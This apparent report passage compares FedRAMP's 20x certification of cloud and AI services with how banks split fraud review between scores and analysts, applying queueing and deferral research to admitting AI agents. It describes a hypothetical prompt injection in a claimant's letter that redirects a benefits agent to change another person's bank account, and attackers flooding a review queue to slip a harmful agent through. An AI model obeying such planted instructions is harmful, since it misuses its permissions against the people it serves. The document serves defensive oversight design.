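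The pilots also showed that much still depends on the assessor. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* described the first pilot's packages as ranging from extremely good to "terribly confusing" and concluded that the traditional method of auditing one control at a time would have to change entirely. After the second pilot, assessors still weren't sure how deeply or widely to test, so two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same service if one tested more of it.

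FedRAMP completed reviews of 13 packages during the first pilot and granted 13 authorisations, so it seems no completed review ended in refusal. The packages may all have been good enough by the end of review, since suppliers could talk to FedRAMP and make corrections. The figures don't show how often the process would catch a serious hidden weakness in a service, or whether the automated evidence would reveal such weaknesses more often than the old documents.

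### Time and cost

The published figures measure different things under each route:

| | Older route | 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised, October 2024 to September 2025 | 131 | 13, all in the pilot |
| Backlog | Nearly 90 at the start of that year, later cleared | 13 of 26 packages still unreviewed when the first pilot ended |
| Reported time | Under 30 days for the final review, after much longer preparation | Under two months for some pilot services |
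| Cost to the supplier | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

The 30 days cover only FedRAMP's final review. The two months come from a pilot, and pilot participants had unusual help. The first three suppliers in the second pilot had all succeeded in the first, and FedRAMP's leaders spent five to six hours with each before it submitted its package. Even so, the first authorisations came on March 6, 2026, 108 days after the second pilot opened. That period includes the suppliers' preparation time, so it isn't comparable with the 30 days either.

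20x removes most of the writing and the search for a sponsor, which could delay a supplier indefinitely. Those savings are probably larger than any saving in the final review, but nobody has published a measurement. Suppliers still had to queue despite the automation. Demand for the first pilot exceeded what FedRAMP's reviewers could handle, and then a government shutdown stopped their meetings with suppliers for about six weeks.

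Costs are even less clear. A 2022 law directed FedRAMP to collect data on what suppliers pay their assessors, but in January 2026 FedRAMP was still proposing to do so (Maynard, 2026, *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes To Cloud Authorization Process*). FedRAMP announced the outcome of that proposal in February but has not published a comparison of costs under the two routes.

### Where 20x stands, and which AI services it admitted

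FedRAMP finished its permanent rules for 20x in June 2026 and began taking applications that summer. It will stop accepting new applications under the older route on June 11, 2027, and existing Rev5 approvals will end on December 31, 2028, according to Mondaq's *Time For A Change* (2026). The new rules replace the old low, moderate and high levels with classes. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, gave the position on November 3:

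| Class | Former level | Full 20x certifications | Pilot certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (a new entry level) | 7 | None listed |
| B | Low | 0 | 12 |
| C | Moderate | 1 | About 14 |
| D | High | 0 | None yet |

Nearly 100 more products had started the process. In mid-October, FedRAMP proposed requirements for a Class D pilot, according to its list of changes (FedRAMP, 2026).

AI companies have benefited from the new route, partly because FedRAMP prioritised them. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that conversational AI for routine use by federal workers would get priority if the supplier could meet the pilot's requirements within two months. ChatGPT was the first service prioritised, in September, followed by Perplexity, an AI search company, in November. Perplexity held a certification at the low level by February 1, 2026, about three months later. It took about a year from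 being prioritised to earn the first full Class C certification. ChatGPT has a pilot certification in Class C, Google's Gemini for Government has one in Class B, and Anthropic has a product in process.

The priority was for AI that answers questions, and Perplexity describes its certified product as providing web search and answers with sources. Some other products are closer to agents. MeriTalk described Gemini for Government as including agentic AI, and Edwards (2026), in *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*, reported on an "agentic trust platform" that helps agencies with compliance. Suppliers use the word "agentic" loosely, so the label doesn't establish what these products can do without a person's approval. An agency could also connect a certified language model to its own payments software, creating an agent that FedRAMP never examined.

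### The official who accepts the risk

After FedRAMP certifies a service, an official at each agency must still decide whether to authorise it there and accept the risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that FedRAMP began calling its own approval a certification in 2026 to avoid confusion with that decision. According to Schellman (2026), an assessment firm, FedRAMP certifies that a standard assessment took place, and doesn't accept risk for the government.

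A person should make this decision, because the danger depends on the use. A chatbot that helps staff rewrite press releases can do much less harm than the same chatbot with access to tax records, and only the agency knows which it is planning. Agencies rely heavily on earlier work. In the year to September 2025, they issued 350 new authorisations that reused an existing FedRAMP assessment. Reuse saves much duplicated reading, but it spreads any mistake in the original assessment to every agency that relied on it.

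Live evidence helps only if agencies look at it. In May 2026, most hadn't yet reviewed a 20x package, and many weren't sure what to do with one. A month later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told three agencies, including the Department of State, to fully carry out continuous monitoring of their cloud services (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*).

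This weakens FedRAMP's answer to the objection that suppliers who choose their own measurements under 20x will choose flattering ones. FedRAMP replies that suppliers must compete to show better measurements than their rivals, and that agencies will prefer those that do. This competition works only if agencies can compare the evidence. FedRAMP also lacks data on how widely agencies use the services it certified in the pilots.

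Others have found the change too fast. FedRAMP acknowledged this in November but noted that more than 17 months had passed between the announcement of 20x and the first Class A certification. That is a fair answer about timing, but it doesn't show agencies whether the new checks find more problems than the old ones did.

### A secure service can still run a misdirected agent

FedRAMP's indicators concern how a supplier secures its service, so they would provide little evidence about whether an agent has been tricked. A benefits office, for example, might use an agent to read claimants' letters and update their records. One letter could contain a prompt injection with instructions to change the bank account on another claimant's file. If the agent followed them, it would use permissions it already has and leave a complete record. The login indicator would stay at 100% because the agent had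 logged in by an approved method.

Good security would still limit the damage. Another indicator requires suppliers to manage the privileges of all accounts securely, and an agent whose account can't edit bank details can't carry out that letter's instructions. But an agent that processes changes of address and payment needs some of those privileges to do its job. Inspecting its account settings can't show whether it will misuse them, because that depends on how it responds to hostile text.

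FedRAMP now lets suppliers release many changes after certification without advance approval, as long as agencies get enough information to understand them. This is sensible for ordinary software, since waiting months for permission can leave a known weakness unfixed. But a new underlying model may make an agent easier to misdirect without changing any security indicator.

NIST has been working on these problems. In January 2025, its AI Safety Institute published work on testing whether attackers can hijack agents through malicious content in the material they read. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked the public in January 2026 for information on securing AI agents, including against such attacks. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how to identify agents, control what they may do and trace their actions. Reliable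 identification would help an agency find out which agent changed a claimant's bank details, and on whose authority. It would also let the agency link a track record to a particular agent. But a correctly identified agent can still obey malicious instructions in a letter.

A supplier could use FedRAMP's method to report another indicator, the share of prompt injections that its agent resisted in the past 30 days. Software could run the known attacks every night and after every change of model. As with planted test cases, an outside red team would have to keep adding new attacks, and the supplier would have to report the results on those separately.

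## Bank account opening: sharing applicants between a score and a few reviewers

FedRAMP authorised 144 cloud services in a year. By comparison, *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) reports that one large European bank received more than 500,000 online account applications in eight months, about 2,000 a day. About 1% were fraudulent. Spending 20 minutes on each application would require more than 80 analysts, so banks let a fraud score decide most cases and give analysts the rest. Researchers have better data on how to divide this work than anyone has on dividing the review of AI agents.

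### Applicants with no history

A fraudster who applies for an account either impersonates a real person or invents one. Once the bank opens the account, the fraudster runs up debt on its credit line or uses the account to receive illicit payments, and the bank bears the loss.

Banks rarely publish the account applications they receive. As a substitute, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (*Turning the Tables*, 2022) released the Bank Account Fraud suite, which has six datasets of one million artificial applications each. They added noise to a real bank's data to protect the applicants, trained a generative model on the result, and used the model to produce new applications with similar patterns. Each application has 30 features, such as the applicant's employment status and whether the phone number is valid. Between 0.85% and 1.5% of applications are fraudulent, depending on the month.

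Clients in the fraud-detection industry typically ask for a score that flags no more than 5% of honest applicants. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) trained a model on the suite and measured 57.9% recall at this setting. With 10,000 applicants, 1% of them fraudulent, it would catch 58 fraudsters, miss 42 and flag 495 honest people, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. The detector in the earlier example is much better, with 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate.

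Jesus and colleagues found that the most accurate models flagged honest applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger ones. A bank may never discover these mistakes, because it usually has to open an account to learn whether the applicant was honest.

### Chow's rule: sending uncertain cases to a person

In 1970, the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to decide. In its simplest form, his rule sends a case to a person when the classifier's confidence falls below a fixed level. The rule can also allow for errors with different costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an applicant is fraudulent, $m$ the cost of admitting a fraudster, $f$ the cost of refusing an honest applicant, and $r$ the cost of review by a person who is always right. Admitting the applicant has an expected cost of $pm$, refusing costs $(1-p)f$, and review costs $r$. Review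 is the cheapest choice when

$$\frac{r}{m} < p < 1-\frac{r}{f}.$$

Suppose a review costs $30 ($20 for the analyst's time and $10 for the applicant's delay), a false refusal costs $500 and a missed fraudster costs $1,000. The bank should then admit applicants whose probability of fraud is below 3%, refuse those above 94% and review the rest. If a missed fraudster costs $50,000 instead, the lower limit falls to 0.06%.

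FiFAR tested this approach with 50 simulated analysts. The system refused the 5% of applicants with the highest scores, assigned the next highest to analysts at random until the analysts had no time left, and accepted the rest. In a typical scenario, where analysts could take a fifth of the cases, the weighted total of errors was 18% lower than with the score alone. The analysts mostly reviewed applicants the score would have accepted, so they could catch fraud it missed.

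### Learning to defer, and analysts with limited time

Chow's rule doesn't account for how good the reviewer is. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which leaves each case to the score or the reviewer, whichever is more likely to be right. If the score has a 70% chance of being right about an applicant and the analyst only 60%, the software decides the case even though the score is uncertain. If the score has a 95% chance and an analyst who specialises in false identities has 99%, the case goes to the analyst. To estimate these chances, the software needs each analyst's past decisions on cases whose outcome later became known.

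Without a limit on workload, this method could send everything to the best analyst. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, added limits in a system called DeCCaF. It takes a batch of cases, such as one day's alerts, and estimates the probability $P_{ij}$ that decision-maker $j$ would be right about case $i$. It then chooses assignments $a_{ij}$, each either 0 or 1, to

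$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}a_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i a_{ij}\le H_j,\qquad \sum_j a_{ij}=1.$$

$H_j$ is the number of cases that $j$ can handle, and the last condition assigns each case to exactly one decision-maker, counting the software as one. Training gives more weight to costly errors.

DeCCaF and FiFAR predate 2025, and both come largely from researchers at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection. Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with nine simulated analysts in six scenarios. It beat the alternatives in five scenarios, and the sixth was inconclusive. On average, it reduced weighted errors by 8.4%. In one scenario, where a missed fraud counted as 1 and a false refusal as 0.057, weighted errors per 100 alerts totaled 4.58 with software alone, 4.0 when cases were assigned at random to analysts and software, and 3.4 with DeCCaF.

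The FiFAR results were less encouraging. With the full mix of analysts, random assignment did better than both methods designed to predict each analyst's mistakes. One of those methods did best when all the analysts followed simpler patterns, which were easier to learn.

Neither study shows whether people catch novel fraud, because the researchers simulated the analysts by changing some of the correct answers, more often for certain kinds of application. In the DeCCaF tests, the software decided only about a tenth of the alerts and analysts shared the rest, so the gains came mainly from matching cases to analysts. But a firm with two reviewers and hundreds of agents has to choose which few cases a person should see.

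Later work treats reviewers as less fixed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a person's accuracy change with the work they have already done, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's testers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes experts who are sometimes unavailable and whose accuracy drifts between perfect and random. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) proposes learning who is good at what while the system runs, within long-term limits on each one's workload.

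### Which applicants a few reviewers should see

In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, people who review only the 288 flagged ones can admit up to 198 honest applicants, but they can't catch the ten attackers among the 9,712 that the detector cleared. A reviewer who recognises 80% of attackers would also admit 18 of the 90 that the detector had stopped, raising the number of attackers admitted from 10 to 28.

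A random 5% sample of the cleared applicants takes about 486 reviews and includes an average of 0.5 of the ten attackers. The organisation could instead review every cleared applicant that asks for high privileges, such as releasing payments or reading passwords. Suppose 500 cleared applicants ask for them, including eight of the ten attackers, because most attackers need that access to steal anything.

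| Whom people review | Reviews | Attackers among them, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged applicants | 288 | 90, all of whom the detector had already stopped |
| A random 5% of cleared applicants | 486 | 0.5 |
| Cleared applicants asking for high privileges | 500 | 8 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 100 |

The privilege rule sends reviewers 16 times as many missed attackers as the random sample does, for almost the same work. This advantage depends on the assumption that 80% of missed attackers ask for high privileges, compared with about 5% of all cleared applicants. Attackers who learn the rule may ask for little at first, so the organisation should also review any admitted agent that later requests more access.

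Some harmful agents need few privileges. For example, the money-radar skill on ClawHub only had to influence its users' choice of financial products. Reviewing a small random sample of the remaining applicants is therefore still useful, because an attacker can't avoid it by requesting few privileges. Sampling 1% of these 9,212 applicants would take 92 reviews.

### When a novel attack gets a confident pass

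Chow's rule works well when the score's mistakes are among the cases it marks as uncertain, but a novel attack may not look uncertain. Suppose a malicious agent closely resembles the harmless ones in the detector's training data and receives a fraud probability of 0.01%. Even when a missed attack costs $50,000, the limit for review is 0.06%, so the agent is not reviewed. The expected loss is $5 according to the score, but $25,000 if the true probability is 50%.

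Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help much, because a rule that sends them the most uncertain cases first would send this one almost last. Learning to defer has the same weakness, since it uses earlier cases to estimate how accurate the model and each reviewer are. In one dataset in the Bank Account Fraud suite, some features help detect fraud in the first six months but not in the last two, to simulate fraudsters adapting. Jesus and colleagues found that models did much worse on it than on a similar dataset where those features stayed useful.

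A system may also stop receiving the evidence that would correct it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts. The system learns how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, but only from the answers that experts check. If a few early successes make one level look safe, the system may accept every answer at that level without expert review and never correct its estimate.

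Their algorithm instead uses the lowest accuracy plausible given the evidence, so it sends more cases to experts until it has enough data. This protects against lucky early results. But it assumes that accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. An attack that appeared after the system had begun to rely on the score at some confidence level could pass without anyone checking it.

A bank usually finds out that it has accepted a fraudster when the person leaves debts unpaid. An agent that secretly copies data may cause no loss that anyone notices, so the organisation may learn as little about the agents it admits as about those it refuses.

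In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proved that old evidence can't guarantee the current fraud rate among automatically approved cases without an assumption about how fast fraud changes. Two worlds could have identical records so far, yet every case approved by the software today could be honest in one and fraudulent in the other. A procedure that uses only the records must make the same decision in both, so its guarantee is false in one of them.

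Deng's remedy is to have people audit a random sample of the approved cases and to treat older audits as weaker evidence. The software may approve a group of cases automatically only if

$$U+L\,a\le \alpha.$$

$U$ is a cautious upper estimate of the fraud rate from the audits, $a$ is the audits' average age, $L$ is how much the fraud rate might rise each period, and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable fraud rate. Somebody has to choose $L$ by judgement, and a new kind of attack can raise the fraud rate by more than $L$ in a period.

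Audits also use the time that automation is meant to save. In Deng's test on online shopping transactions, where outcomes took three days to arrive, the total share of cases needing a person was lowest at a moderate audit rate:

| Share of cases randomly audited | Share needing human review in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At 5%, the system had too little evidence to approve as many cases automatically, while at the higher rates the audits took up more of the analysts' time.

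Deng also tried the method on the Bank Account Fraud data, expecting it to send every case to human reviewers under the most pessimistic assumption about change. It still approved about 99% automatically, probably because the test allowed 2% fraud among approved applicants. Only 1.3% of all applicants were fraudulent, so the bank could have met the limit by approving everyone.

An organisation admitting agents would need a much lower limit. In the running example, attackers make up about 0.1% of the cleared applicants. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 reviews without finding an attacker. At 486 reviews per batch of 10,000 applicants, this would take about six batches, and the earliest reviews might be out of date by then.

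### Reviewers, queues and delay

If an organisation receives 500 submissions a day and each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all takes 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour days. That leaves almost no spare time, which matters because submissions arrive unevenly.

The effect is easiest to see with one reviewer. If submissions arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution with an average of $s$ minutes, the average time from submission to decision is

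$$T=\frac{s}{1-\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the load, the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up. With 20-minute reviews, the average is 100 minutes at 80% load and 400 minutes at 95%. The reviewer handles 19% more cases at the higher load, but each applicant waits four times as long for an answer.

A team that shares one queue does much better, because a new case goes to whoever is free first. Under the same assumptions, with all 500 submissions arriving during working hours, the averages are:

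| Reviewers | Load | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 99% | 135 minutes |
| 22 | 95% | 33 minutes |
| 26 | 80% | 21 minutes |

Adding a 22nd reviewer shortens the average applicant's wait by more than an hour and a half. These figures assume that any reviewer can handle any submission. If only one reviewer understands payment agents, those agents must wait for that person, even when other reviewers are free.

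A selective design needs far fewer people. If reviewers see only the flagged applicants, the cleared ones that ask for high privileges, and 1% of the rest, they do 880 reviews per 10,000 submissions, or 44 a day. Two reviewers could just manage this, with an average time of 125 minutes. A third would reduce the average to 26 minutes.

The timing of shifts matters as well. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated fraud review for Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. Pix rules let a bank hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, the payment goes through if no analyst has decided by then. Scheduling analysts for the times when alerts arrive reduced the share of alerts that expired from 52% to 2%, with no increase in total hours. The researchers assumed a typical review time of six minutes because they found no public figure, so other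 teams' numbers will probably differ.

Saketos and colleagues take the queue into account when deciding whether to send a case to an expert. Their model assigns a cost to each case waiting in the queue, each expert review, and each wrong answer from the software. A case goes to an expert only if the expected cost of accepting the software's answer exceeds the combined cost of the review and the delay it causes for later cases. The system is therefore less likely to send a case to an expert when the queue is long.

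This makes sense for honest questions but would be dangerous when admitting agents. An attacker could submit hundreds of worthless agents to lengthen the queue, then submit the harmful one when the software is accepting more cases without review. Letting a case through when its time expires creates the same opportunity. An organisation can avoid this by keeping agents out, or limiting them to harmless tasks, until a reviewer is free.

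### How the stakes change whom to review

The total cost of an admission system can be written as

$$C=rR+wW+fF+mM.$$

$R$ is the number of reviews, $W$ the hours that honest applicants spend waiting, $F$ the number of honest applicants refused and $M$ the number of attackers admitted. The lower-case letters are the cost of each. Suppose again that a review costs $20, that an honest applicant who is reviewed loses half an hour worth $10, and that a false refusal costs $500. Reviewers recognise 80% of attackers and wrongly refuse 5% of honest applicants. For the same 10,000 applicants, the results are:

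| Design | Honest applicants refused | Attackers admitted | Total if a missed attack costs $1,000 | Total if it costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone flagged | 198 | 10 | $109,000 | $599,000 |
| Review everyone flagged | 10 | 28 | $41,000 | $1,413,000 |
| Refuse everyone flagged, and review cleared applicants asking for high privileges | 223 | 3.6 | $130,000 | $306,000 |
| Refuse everyone flagged, and review all the others | 683 | 2 | $635,000 | $733,000 |

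When a missed attack costs $1,000, the cheapest of the four designs has reviewers recheck flagged applicants. When it costs $50,000, that design is the most expensive, because the reviewers release 18 attackers that the detector had stopped. Their time is then better spent on cleared applicants that ask for high privileges. The best choice among these designs changes when a missed attack costs about $4,650. Reviewing every cleared applicant is worthwhile only when a missed attack costs more than roughly $317,000.

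Chow's limits move in the same way once they allow for reviewers' mistakes. Let $h$ be the share of attackers that reviewers recognise and $g$ the share of honest applicants they wrongly refuse, with $r$ now including the $10 delay. Review is cheaper than admission when

$$h\,p\,m > r+g(1-p)f,$$

and cheaper than refusal when

$$(1-g)(1-p)f > r+(1-h)\,p\,m.$$

| Cost of a missed attack | Admit without review below | Refuse without review above |
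|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 6.7% | 66% |
| $50,000 | 0.14% | 4.2% |

About 31% of the flagged applicants are attackers, so on average they should go to a reviewer at the lower stakes and be refused at the higher ones. Among cleared applicants asking for high privileges, 1.6% are attackers, so they can be admitted without review at the lower stakes but need review at the higher ones.

These prices are invented, and an organisation would have to estimate its own. It can also change them. If capping a new agent's payments at $1,000 limits the loss from a missed attack to that amount, the cheapest design costs $41,000 instead of $306,000, and 213 more honest applicants get in. Part of that saving would be offset by the loss of business that capped agents can't do.

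### Where agents differ from bank customers

Banks and organisations that admit AI agents both have a limited number of reviewers to judge unfamiliar applicants, few of whom are harmful. The same arithmetic of queues and rare attackers therefore applies to both.

An agent is much easier to resubmit than a bank application. A fraudster refused by a bank needs another stolen or invented identity to try again, while an agent's maker can copy it, change some wording or code, and submit it under a new account within minutes. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing the detector, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 versions will pass. That figure would be lower if similar versions fail for the same reason, but could be higher if the attacker learns from each refusal. A detector that stops 90% of submissions may therefore stop far fewer than 90% of determined attackers.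 The organisation can count attempts by each verified operator and compare new submissions with those it has already refused.

Copying an attack many times can also expose the attacker. A 5% random sample has a 5% chance of including any one missed attack, but if 100 copies get through, the chance that it includes at least one is over 99%. Once a reviewer recognises one copy, software can search for the rest. Random samples are therefore much better at finding large campaigns, like the hundreds of similar skills on ClawHub, than a single agent built for one target.

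An agent can also change after admission in ways that a bank customer can't. If each important update counts as a new application, 1,000 admitted agents with one such update a month would need 333 hours of review each month. That is work for about two full-time people, in addition to reviewing new applicants.

Banks can also estimate $p$ much more reliably. They have hundreds of thousands of past applications with known outcomes, while two experienced reviewers disagreed on a third of the flagged skills that Etteib and colleagues gave them. If a model judge gives an agent a 3% chance of being malicious, nobody can yet check whether about 3% of such agents are. Chow's limits are therefore hard to apply to agents, but an organisation can see which privileges an agent requests without estimating any probability.
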